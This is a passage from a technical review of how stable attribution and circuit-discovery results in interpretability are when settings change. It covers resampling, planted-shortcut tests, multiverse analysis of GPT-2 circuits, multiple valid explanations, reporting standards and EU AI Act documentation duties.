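|---|---|---|
| 100 resamples of the same data | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts (agreement task excluded) | 0.799 | 0.150 |

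The low overlap for resamples is surprising, since a new dataset should differ from the original at least as much as a resample does. One possible reason is that a resample is less varied than a new dataset of the same size. It is drawn with replacement, so it repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of the originals.

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the year task. The versions differed in how they combined scores across examples and in the replacement value. The circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet their errors were 0.20 and 0.19, so error is not a reason to prefer either one.

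For indirect objects, one pair of circuits shared only one edge, but both disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs, so neither explains much. For subject-verb agreement, the circuits from all seven combinations of settings had an overlap of at least 0.53 with the most typical circuit, although errors were also above 70%. All these circuits had only 3 to 33 edges, so a few borderline edges can change the overlap considerably.

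They recommend repeating every circuit search on at least 100 resamples and reporting the average overlap between the circuits and the spread of the error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8; their own average was 0.561. They also recommend justifying the settings, testing alternatives, and varying the strength of the intervention. When they corrupted prompts with noise in GPT-2 small, the overlap was most erratic at a noise amplitude of about 0.2.

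### Separating sampling variance from dependence on a setting

More data reduces an attribution's sampling variance but not its dependence on a setting. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of σ across inputs, its average over n independent inputs has a standard error of σ/√n, so quadrupling the number of inputs halves the error. The difference between the true averages under two settings does not depend on n.

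Suppose a circuit can include only one of two edges. Their true average effects are 1.0 and 0.9 under setting A, and 0.8 and 0.9 under setting B. Each effect has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors are independent and roughly normal.

| Number of inputs | A selects the first edge | B selects the first edge |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76% | 24% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Resampling would show that neither choice is reliable with 25 inputs. With 400, each analyst would get the same edge almost every time and could report high stability, even though the two analysts' edges would differ.

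To separate the two causes, an analyst can compare the settings on the same resamples of the data, then repeat the comparison with more data. If the disagreement between settings shrinks toward zero, it was mostly noise. If the results under each setting become more consistent but the settings still disagree, the conclusion depends on the setting.

More data makes a result more precise only for the population the data came from. Ten thousand sentences from one template give a precise result for that template but may reveal little about another. The analyst therefore has to treat the choice of template, language or document type as a setting and vary it deliberately.

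### Known mechanisms and planted shortcuts

An analyst can avoid circularity by testing an attribution method on a model whose mechanism is already known. Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which Bastings and colleagues plant a shortcut, a pattern of words that reveals the label, in a text classifier's training data. Bastings's team confirms that the classifier uses the shortcut, then checks whether the attribution method ranks those words near the top.

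The confirmation step is essential because a model may not use an available shortcut. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) plants shortcuts for classifiers that take both images and text as input, and keeps only inputs where the prediction follows the shortcut despite contrary evidence. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how much classifiers rely on a shortcut. It adds a colored block, with one color per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trains a separate classifier at each rate. As the classifiers rely more on the block, an accurate attribution method should assign less importance to the original image content.

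In weaker designs, the correct answer rests on an assumption about what the model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds that don't predict the class, and treats the whole shape as the correct answer. This rules out the background as evidence for the class, but a network could identify a triangle from one corner, and a method that correctly highlighted only that corner would lose points.

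Even when the mechanism is known, evaluators must choose which question an attribution should answer. The compiled X-Proportion model, for example, had two correct circuits. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) generates data from known causal rules and scores attributions by how well they match the causal effects. If a model computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ causes x₂ to take the same value, raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 2. A benchmark based on causal effects would reward giving x₁ twice the credit of x₂, while one based on the model's formula would reward equal credit.

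Two tests can also disagree about which attribution method is best, even when the correct attribution is known. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) traces a model's behavior to synthetic training data of known origin. Influence functions, which estimate how much training data affected the model, did best when the test removed the top-ranked data and retrained the model. TracIn was better at concentrating shortcut-related data in the top 5% of its ranking, with an enrichment of 1.81 times, compared with 1.60 for influence functions.

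Failures on planted shortcuts generalize better than successes. If a setting misses a strong signal that the model certainly uses, an analyst has good reason to distrust it on similar but weaker signals. Success at finding a bright block in a fixed position is much weaker evidence that the setting will work on a model that combines hundreds of faint cues. Rankings may also differ between tests. The z⁺ rule, for example, did poorly on signals planted in biological networks but well on scenes of cubes and spheres.

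The planted signal can also favor particular settings. For example, integrated gradients from a black baseline would miss a black block but could detect a white one. The test is most useful when the analyst plants several kinds of signal that resemble the suspected shortcut, uses the same architecture and type of data as the model under study, and chooses the settings before looking at the real case.

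## Testing a conclusion across all defensible settings

Evaluation metrics and planted shortcuts can rule out some bad settings, but they usually leave several that a competent analyst could defend. The analyst can run them all and count how often the conclusion stays the same. Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed this method in 2016 and called it multiverse analysis. Their version covered choices in data processing, and later researchers extended it to every choice in a study.

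### How a multiverse analysis works

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe a general procedure for the social sciences. Adapted to attribution, it has four steps:

1. List the settings that could reasonably have been different, with the options for each and a source for every option, such as a published study that used it.
2. Fix the rule that turns a raw result into a conclusion.
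3. Drop combinations that make no sense, then run all the others.
4. Report how far the conclusions agree, and which runs failed.

The second step matters because raw results almost never match exactly. Two circuits may each have hundreds of edges, so before seeing them the analyst needs to write a rule for turning each circuit into a conclusion, such as naming which third of the layers (early, middle or late) holds most of the circuit.

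A well-known example is the reanalysis of a 2014 study that claimed hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths than those with masculine names. In 2020, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues reanalyzed the data with 1,728 specifications and found that the claim depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers. They presented the results as a specification curve, a chart that sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and marks the settings that produced each one below it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that option probably drives the result. A chart with 1,728 columns would be unreadable, so they plotted only 250 specifications, 50 from the two extremes and 200 chosen at random.

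Some findings keep the same direction across all settings. Linde and colleagues reran a study that found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. All 144 combinations of settings gave a positive estimate, although some of the uncertainty intervals included zero.

Researchers disagree about how to use the results. Simonsohn and colleagues wanted a joint statistical test over all specifications, while Steegen and colleagues did not intend the method to produce a single number. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, argue that readers should always interpret an estimate together with the settings that produced it. This is good advice for attribution, because changing the baseline or ablation may change the question being answered.

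### Measuring agreement

Two numbers summarize how far the conclusions agree. If N specifications produce a conclusion and n_c of them produce conclusion c, then

share of the commonest conclusion = largest n_c / N

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different conclusions. Suppose we use ten specifications to locate a behavior in a model's layers, and six give "early", three "late" and one "middle". Of the 45 possible pairs, 15 agree on "early" and 3 agree on "late", so the other 27 disagree. The flip rate is 27/45 = 0.6. The share of specifications that give the most common conclusion is also 0.6, but this is a coincidence, since more disagreement generally raises the flip rate and lowers the share.

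| Split of the specifications | Share of the commonest | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 16, 3, 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The highest possible flip rate depends on how many conclusions the rule allows. In a large grid, the maximum is about 0.5 with two possible conclusions and about 0.89 with nine. A flip rate of 0.4 is therefore close to the worst case for a yes-or-no claim but fairly good for one with nine possible conclusions.

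Neither the share nor the flip rate is the probability that a conclusion is true. In the loan example, two of the four baselines gave the statement "both raised the score, income more", so its share was 50%, and the flip rate was 0.83. If the analyst adds two more weak applicants as baselines, (2, 0) and (1, 1), both also give that statement. The share rises to 67% and the flip rate falls to 0.6, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the model.

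### A grid of 15,840 specifications

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Ajay Mahale applied the method to circuits in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent auditors with the same software would write compatible statements about a model, as they would need to for the technical documentation EU law requires. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the options, the analysis and the pass marks before running the main grid.

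The last column of the table gives the flip rate among specifications that use the same option for a given setting. It shows how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on that setting.

| Setting | Options | Flip rate with this setting fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 7 planned, 6 ran | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
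| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the ablations don't use corrupted prompts, so the plan came to 1,540 circuit searches. The four metrics and three thresholds gave 12 ways to select a circuit from each search, for a total of 18,480 specifications. Every search with one of the objectives crashed because of a library error, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

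A short program wrote the claims, each giving the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible claims occurred. The flip rate was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine claims. The most common claim, at 41.1%, was that the circuit was distributed and mainly in the early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers. Two auditors who each ran one defensible specification could easily have submitted these two claims about the same model doing the same task.

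The circuits themselves also differed. The median pair had only 4% of its combined edges in common.

Agreeing on any single setting would help only a little. Even with the metric fixed, 59.4% of pairs disagreed. Fixing the ablation alone would lower the flip rate by only 3 percentage points, even though the combination of ablation and corrupted prompt explained 79% of the variation in circuit size. Most of the disagreement therefore remains when everyone uses the same ablation, which weakens the defense that results disagree because different ablations test different things.

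Mahale proposes an acceptance rule for such claims. An auditor chooses a tolerance α and accepts the evidence only if the most common claim has a share of at least 1 − α. Mahale considers tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%, so a share of 41.1% is too low for all three.

Under this rule, a regulator does not have to decide which setting is correct. As written, however, the rule tests what share of settings produce the most common claim, which may differ from the claim the company submits, so it should also require the two to match. It also measures only whether the settings agree, so a false claim could pass. The z⁺ rule gives almost the same heat map for every class, and a grid built only from variants of z⁺ could pass easily. A claim vague enough to fit any circuit would also pass.

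### How circuit size distorts the totals

The circuits in Mahale's grid ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and these size differences limit the overlap in every figure that compares all pairs. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, they still share only 0.1% of their combined edges. According to Mahale's counts for each size, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so those pairs can't overlap by more than 4% even if one circuit contains the other. The median overlap of 4% is therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it appears.

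Circuit size also affects the flip rate, because the claim includes whether a circuit is "sparse" or "distributed". Mahale removed size from the claim, leaving only the layers, and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit set in advance.

That lower figure includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all produced the same claim and so added many agreeing pairs. Without them, the flip rate among circuits of equal size is about 45%. This rate is arguably more relevant, because a 10,000-edge circuit contains almost a third of the model's 32,491 edges and so does little to narrow down where the behavior comes from.

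Pooling also reversed a comparison with random circuits of the same sizes.

| Flip rate | All pairs | Pairs of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits from the searches | 73.2% | 27.5% |
| Random circuits | 67.7% | 42.3% |

Among circuits of the same size, those from the searches are steadier on average than random ones, and they are steadier at every size up to 200 edges. The searches therefore detect something about the model, even though analysts with different settings would often place it in different layers. Random circuits look steadier over all pairs because 45% of the grid consists of circuits with 1,000 or more edges. A random circuit that large touches every attention head and MLP block in the model, so it always produces the same claim.

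Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem when they pooled circuits from five language models. Across the models, larger circuits had more of their edges in common between conditions, with a correlation of 0.96, but within individual models, the correlation averaged 0.01.

### Weak points in Mahale's study

The grid covers one model and one task. Mahale registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m with 924 searches, but the results don't appear to be out as of early December 2026. Larger models have more layers where a behavior could be located, so their flip rates could be higher or lower.

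The 52.3% discard rate is a bigger concern because it was so uneven. Only 0.3% of specifications that used comprehensiveness failed to produce a circuit, compared with 78% of those that used sufficiency. As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the claims instead of a quarter. The imbalance remains, although Mahale disclosed it before locking the plan.

An auditor can also learn from failed runs. If "no circuit found" counted as a tenth conclusion, it would be the most common, at 52%. The leading claim about early layers would fall to about 20%, and the flip rate would be about 67%.

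Mahale also wrote the rule that turns circuits into claims. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% when the boundaries between size classes changed, and was 57% when size was dropped from the claims without matching the circuits. A simpler claim with only two versions, meant for people affected by a model's decision, still flipped in 39.5% of pairs. The result therefore doesn't depend on one fine distinction. However, Mahale devised all these variants, and a claim about what particular attention heads do might be more stable than one about layers.

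Adding defensible specifications can lower the flip rate. If ten new ones all agreed with the most common conclusion in the example split of 6, 3 and 1, the rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.35. Mahale calls the flip rate a lower bound because the software doesn't offer optimal ablation, which is also defensible, but that omission alone doesn't establish a lower bound.

### Can different circuits carry out one mechanism?

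Searches may find different circuits because the model can route the same computation in several interchangeable ways. In that case, the flip rate partly measures which route each search happened to find. Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees a string of random words, then the start of the string again, and has to repeat the word that came next. For each model, they varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran three searches per condition.

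Circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also consistently bigger. An analyst could have concluded that these models copy rare words by a different mechanism. To test this, Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured accuracy on every band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three conditions alone restored nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

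They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorized answer after another. Circuits for the two cues overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same cue. Edges specific to one cue gave no benefit on the other.

Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 grid don't behave alike. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on an example 60.3% of the time, but circuits with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would match about 59.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

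This reply is weaker than it looks because the 10-edge circuits, a third of the total, were right on only about half of the examples, no better than guessing between the two names. These circuits can't do the task, so they have no common function to detect. By contrast, nearly all of Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Still, kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, so their few errors mostly fell on different examples.

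Makou and colleagues' evidence has gaps too. In the four larger models, their circuits agreed with each other on 78% to 93% of examples, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% even if their errors were unrelated. The tests with added edges are more convincing, but they treat an edge as the same at every token position, so they could miss a mechanism that uses the same edges in different places. The results also depended on the choice of ablation. The added edges helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the other bands with resampling. This advantage disappeared with zero ablation, but the larger models then did the task so badly that there was little left to measure.

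Even if the objection is right, it doesn't justify a claim such as "the model does this in its early layers". If equally good circuits exist in early and late layers, the claim is wrong about location whether the model has one mechanism or several.

### When several explanations fit

Maxime Méloux and co-workers showed in 2025 that even an exhaustive search may leave more than one valid explanation. They used networks so small that they could check every candidate. As Makou and colleagues describe, Méloux's team trained the networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. They then either found a circuit and worked out its algorithm, or started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Several circuits made no errors, a single circuit could fit several algorithms, and several algorithms could fit a single network. The number of valid explanations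 grew quickly with the size of the network. Because the team had checked every candidate, a poor search or too little data could not explain the lack of a unique answer.

For example, a network could have two identical neurons, A and B, that each copy the input, and an output that is 1 if at least one of them is active. A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce every output, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful.

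One response is to require an explanation to pass more tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a proof that also testing single components restores a unique answer in the case of parallel paths. In the example, ablating either A or B alone in the full network changes nothing. If the network relied only on A, ablating A would break it, and the same goes for B, so only the explanation that includes both neurons fits. However, this test may not distinguish between two algorithms that fit the same circuit.

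Another response is that tiny networks trained on logic may be unusual. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested part of this on three pretrained language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The prompts were two-step questions. In one about *The Lion King*, the first step leads to Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer the first step's answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The table counts the questions for which two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer.

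| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Questions with two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. The experiment shows that different neurons can disrupt or redirect an answer, but not that different circuits can each produce it.

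Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of that second kind in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the indirect object task, with a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges. That is 4.1% of their combined edges, almost the same as the median overlap in Mahale's grid. A low overlap therefore doesn't show that either circuit is wrong.

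Chen, Jin and colleagues searched specifically for circuits that differ, so their result shows that such pairs exist but not how often an ordinary search would find them. The two circuits also aren't simply backups for each other. When the researchers removed one from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though the remainder included 93% of the other circuit's edges. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are vital or the many extra edges interfere.

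Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them select, which removes edges that appear only by chance. But as Chen, Jin and colleagues found more good circuits, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. Edges kept from three similar searches may therefore be missing from some of the circuits found by a search that looks for alternatives.

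Noise from small samples or gradient approximations can also make a circuit unstable, as Méloux and colleagues point out, so instability doesn't prove that several explanations are correct.

### Who decides which settings are defensible

Every flip rate depends on the list of options. Linde, Sun and Chan describe a dispute over a study that used 3.6 billion specifications and seemed to show that findings in political science are not robust. A critic objected that many specifications were poorly justified, for instance because they broke the assumptions of the regression model. When most of the unjustified ones were removed, the estimates became more stable.

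Mahale requires a published source for each option, which prevents an analyst from inventing settings to get a desired result. But flawed settings can still meet this requirement. Researchers have published work with zero ablation, and later evidence showed that it can make a helpful attention head look harmful. The search objective that crashed every time was a normal option in the library. Mahale's grid also included tiny circuits that could not do the task, which few analysts would defend as explanations of it.

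An analyst who wants a stricter list of options needs reasons for exclusion that don't depend on the result. They can exclude an option that gives wrong answers on a model with a known mechanism, or a circuit whose accuracy falls below a threshold agreed in advance. Excluding an option because it disagrees with the others would hide the disagreement the test is meant to detect. Someone with no stake in the conclusion is better placed to make these decisions. If experts disagree about an option, the analyst can report the flip rate with and without it.

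The list should also separate settings that change the question from those that don't. The opposite signs for income in the loan example count as a disagreement if the claim is "income raised the score", but not if each claim names its baseline. In that case, the analyst should run a separate grid for each baseline and vary only the settings that don't change the question.

### Cheaper partial grids

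Few teams can run more than a thousand circuit searches for one claim. The alternative that takes the least compute is to start from a default and change one setting at a time. For the seven settings in Mahale's plan, this would take 26 specifications instead of 18,480. But this approach misses conclusions that change only when two settings change together. Suppose an analyst has two ablations and two metrics, and the conclusion is "late layers" unless both the ablation and the metric differ from the default. Changing one at a time gives "late layers" every time. Circuits carry this risk, since the ablation and the type of corrupted prompt affected circuit size in Mahale's grid mainly in combination.

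A random sample of the full grid includes such combinations. With 100 claims from random specifications, the estimated share of the most common claim would typically be within 10 percentage points of the true share. That is precise enough to show that a share of 41% fails a requirement of 80%. At Mahale's discard rate, an analyst would have needed about 210 random specifications to get 100 claims, which would have taken at most about a sixth of the searches. A small sample can also show that a claim passes. If 14 random specifications all give the same claim, the analyst can be 95% confident that its share of the grid is above 80%. For the same confidence that the share is above 95%, 59 specifications must all agree.

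A few hand-picked runs are much less reliable. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026), a biology study, measured what share of 6,000 cells got a different predicted fate when the model's configuration changed. With eight configurations, the share ranged from 0.7% to 20.3% depending on which eight the researchers used. The variety of configurations mattered more than their number. Twenty-four configurations of a single algorithm gave 3.8%, while 24 that covered two algorithms gave 17.3%. An analyst who varies only the seed and the number of integration steps could therefore report hundreds of agreeing runs without testing the choices most likely to change the conclusion.

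Linde and colleagues recommend a "mini-multiverse", a small grid of the most important choices. They add that selecting those choices is itself a researcher degree of freedom, so the analyst should register the selection before running the analysis. For circuits, Mahale's results suggest varying the metric first. Trying several metrics with each search adds little work because the search doesn't have to be repeated.

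## Reporting how robust an attribution is

A test across settings helps readers only if the study lists the settings and reports the result for each. Researchers have proposed several reporting standards for attribution, but none covers both.

### What existing standards ask for

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for authors and reviewers to use with methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. The field has not agreed on a standard. The right-hand column of the table shows their answers for a credit-risk model explained with TreeSHAP.

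| Item | What the study should state | Entry for the credit-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the output to explain | Boosted decision trees, probability of default |
| R2 | What counts as one feature, and how the display treats the values | 14 columns of a table |
| R3 | The baseline | 1,000 records from the training data |
| R4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | Interventional version |
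| R5 | The path or sampling scheme | Exact calculation over the trees |
| R6 | Which formal properties hold | Seven, among them completeness |
| R7 | Approximation error, samples and seeds | No sampling error |
| R8 | Whether attributions change when the model's parameters or the training labels are random | They change almost completely |
| R9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
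| R10 | Known weaknesses that may apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

A paper that followed this checklist would leave little doubt about which question its attributions answer. But the checklist requires only the settings used, not results under other settings. The last entry notes a strong correlation, which is when the interventional and conditional versions of TreeSHAP can disagree. No item requires running the conditional version, so a paper could complete all ten items truthfully and still publish a ranking that the conditional version reverses. The stability measures in R9 don't test for this reversal, because they track how attributions respond to small changes in the input. The example also omits the stability measure. The checklist excludes circuits, which don't give each input feature a share of the credit.

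For circuits, Miller and colleagues advise researchers to describe the exact ablation and decide which task they expect the circuit to perform. Researchers who define a circuit by its edges should test it by ablating edges, and those who define it at particular token positions should test it at those positions. Miller and colleagues also want results for the worst cases as well as the average. These details tell readers what the test measured, but a researcher can follow the advice and still run only one ablation when several suit the claim equally well.

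In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) focus more on how the field checks its results after publication. Their main example involves small networks that learn group operations, such as combining two shuffles of a deck of cards into one. A 2023 paper concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices, while a 2024 paper concluded that they sort the shuffles into classes called cosets. Both passed peer review. A third paper later found that each was partly right, and that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

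Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time. They also propose software that records which assumptions each claim depends on. If later evidence discredited zero ablation for some task, the software could flag every claim that relied on it, but only in papers that had stated which ablation they used.

They also list ten steps for auditing an activation patching study. One step is to repeat the study with other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts. They illustrate the audit with an imaginary model that reads patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The imaginary study measures how much each component raises the probability of "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several components that had seemed important have no effect or a negative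 one.

For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" a logit of 1 each, and an unrelated word a logit of 2. If patching a component lowers the unrelated word's logit to 0, the probabilities of "urgent" and "non-urgent" both double from 21% to 42%, so the model still favors neither answer. The auditors are right to reject the claim that the component drives the medical decision, although the probability does correctly measure how likely the model is to output "urgent". Lan and colleagues did not set out to write detailed guidelines, and they don't specify how many alternatives an auditor should try or how much disagreement is too much.

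### A standard in three levels

These proposals could be combined into a short standard, with stricter requirements for claims that matter more:

1. For any attribution, state the value of every setting and the reason for it, including software defaults. List the settings that the team tried and dropped.
2. For a finding that other people will build on, write the claim down first. Then show the result under at least two other defensible values of each influential setting, and under at least one combination of changes.
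3. For a high-stakes claim, such as one that a company uses to show that a model is safe, fix the plan in advance and report a full grid. Include failed runs, and break the results down by setting.

The first level would expose a concealed search like the one Simmons and colleagues demonstrated with the Beatles song, provided researchers answer honestly. The second level requires alternatives that differ in substance, so two nearly black images don't count as two baselines. If any alternative reverses the claim, researchers have to narrow it, no matter how many others support it.

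At the third level, the plan should contain the list of settings, the rule that turns results into a claim, and the pass mark. *Explanation Multiplicity* is a good model. Its author wrote two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible outcome, and kept a dated log of departures from the plan. The log records whether the author made each decision before or after seeing the result it affected. If the full grid is too large to run, a random sample can replace it.

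Which settings are influential depends on the method. The table suggests an order based on the experiments and worked examples in the preceding sections.

| Type of analysis | Vary first | Vary next | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline method | The baseline and, for Shapley values, the interventional or conditional version | The path | Either of the first two can reverse a conclusion in a model with only two inputs |
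| Taylor method | The expansion point or propagation rule, especially near the output | The order and the weights | Some rules ranked a planted signal first every time, others in less than two thirds of cases |
| Ablation study | The metric, then the replacement value together with the corrupted prompt | The search method, nodes or edges, circuit size | The metric influenced the claims most in the GPT-2 grid |
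| Lens | The type of lens and the kind of text used to fit it | The target, the layers read, the word list | English and Chinese fitting texts often gave different top tokens |

The number of integration steps or samples doesn't need a place in this order, because it affects only accuracy.

### Wording a claim that depends on a setting

A setting that defines the question belongs in the same sentence as the finding, because many readers never reach the methods section. For example, "income lowered the score" would become "income lowered the score compared with the average approved applicant". The margin of error should include the effects of random seeds and of settings that change only accuracy.

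If the result changes among settings that were all meant to answer the same question, the disagreement is the finding. A paper might report, for example:

> GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object in its early layers.

A single circuit search could support this sentence. The results in *Explanation Multiplicity* support a different one:

Circuit searches gave conflicting answers about where GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object. Of 7,561 specifications that produced a circuit, 47.9% placed most of it in the early layers, 43.6% in the late layers and 8.5% in the middle. Another 8,279 specifications produced no circuit.

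The second version is longer and less exciting, but a reader who plans to edit the early layers can see from it that the evidence for doing so is weak.

### A filled-in report

The following report meets the second level. The model, the study and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, written before the runs | Of the model's 384 attention heads, head 14.3 has the largest effect on whether it correctly calls an invoice "late" or "open" |
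| Data | 400 prompts such as "Due 3 May. Today is 9 May. The invoice is", half with each answer |
| What the team ablated | One whole head at a time, at the last token, in a normal run |
| Replacement value | The head's activation on the same prompt with the due date moved to the other side of today's date, because this changes the answer and little else |
| Metric | Logit of the right word minus logit of the wrong word, averaging 4.0 in the intact model, because the claim concerns the choice between the two words |
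| Sampling error | Head 14.3 ranked first in 98 of 100 resamples of the prompts |
| Settings tried and dropped | Zero ablation, under which head 14.3 ranked third. The model then gave neither word on 61% of prompts |
| Not tested | Compensation by later heads |

The team then changed the replacement value, the metric and the format of the dates.

| Change from the main run | Effect of ablating head 14.3 | Rank among 384 heads |
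|---|---|---|
| None | Logit difference falls by 1.4 | 1 |
| Mean activation over all prompts | Logit difference falls by 0.8 | 1 |
| Activation from a random prompt | Logit difference falls by 0.7 | 1 |
| Probability of the right word as the metric | Falls from 0.90 to 0.79 | 1 |
| Accuracy as the metric | Falls from 99% to 93% | 1 |
| Mean activation, with probability as the metric | Falls from 0.90 to 0.84 | 1 |
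| Dates in the form 03/05/2026 | Logit difference falls by 0.5 | 6 |
| Dates in the form 2026-05-03 | Logit difference falls by 0.4 | 9 |

The smaller effects in the second and third rows are shifts. A random prompt has the same answer as the original half the time, and the mean lies between the activations for the two answers, so both replacements disturb the model less. The head still ranks first. The date format produces a reversal, so the team has to narrow its claim:

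> When the prompt spells out the month, head 14.3 has the largest effect of any head on whether the model correctly calls an invoice late or open. This held for three replacement values and three metrics, but not for zero ablation, which often stopped the model from giving either answer. With numeric dates, the head ranked sixth or ninth.

Readers who think the team was wrong to drop zero ablation can see what it would have changed.

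### Objections

Testing more settings takes more computation, though often less than the number of settings suggests. The eight rows above require only five sets of ablations, because the other three rows reuse saved outputs. A full grid can require far more. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that measuring agreement takes little computation compared with the searches, but that study ran more than a thousand searches on a small model. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive testing becomes impractical on the largest models. A team without enough computation for the third level can still meet the second, and should then make a weaker claim.

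An analyst could also pad the grid with near-copies of a setting that supports the claim. The second level is less vulnerable to this because one reversal is enough to narrow the claim, whatever share of the settings support it. At the third level, a breakdown by setting would show whether the disagreement comes from the few settings that really differ. It also helps to let someone who doubts the claim add settings before anyone runs them.

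Agreement between settings can mislead when they all share a flaw, as in a grid built only from variants of the z⁺ rule. Item R8 of the checklist can help detect this. If the analyst replaces the parameters of the later layers with random numbers and the attributions barely change, their agreement is little evidence about what those layers learned. Lan and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2025 that automated labeling can produce plausible-looking features even in a model with random parameters. Randomizing parameters wouldn't detect every shared flaw, such as the blind spot of several dark baselines, so planted signals are still useful.

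The most serious objection is that a grid may average over different questions, such as the two about indirect objects that zero and mean ablation are used to answer. Giving each question its own grid avoids this, but it also lets an analyst dismiss any unwelcome result as the answer to another question. The analyst should therefore have to name the question before the runs and keep every setting that fits it, whatever the results. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that they explain the same output in the same units, then comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, then ruling out approximation error. The disagreement is substantive only if it remains after all three checks.

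### What EU law asks of explanations

Attribution evidence might help meet two duties under the EU AI Act, one for the provider that develops a high-risk system and one for the deployer that uses it.

According to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 11*, a provider must prepare technical documentation before putting a high-risk system on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation has to show that the system complies with the law, and smaller companies may use a simplified form. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Three of its points matter most for attribution:

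- Point 2(b) asks for design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms".
- Points 2(e) and 3 cover human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs.
- Point 2(g) asks for testing procedures, metrics, and dated and signed test reports.

None of these points requires an attribution or a circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* treats circuits as possible evidence of a system's general logic, but Annex IV lists that logic alongside the main design choices and what the provider built the system to optimize. A provider could plausibly describe all three without analyzing what the network learned, so an unstable circuit needn't prevent compliance, though it would be poor evidence to include.

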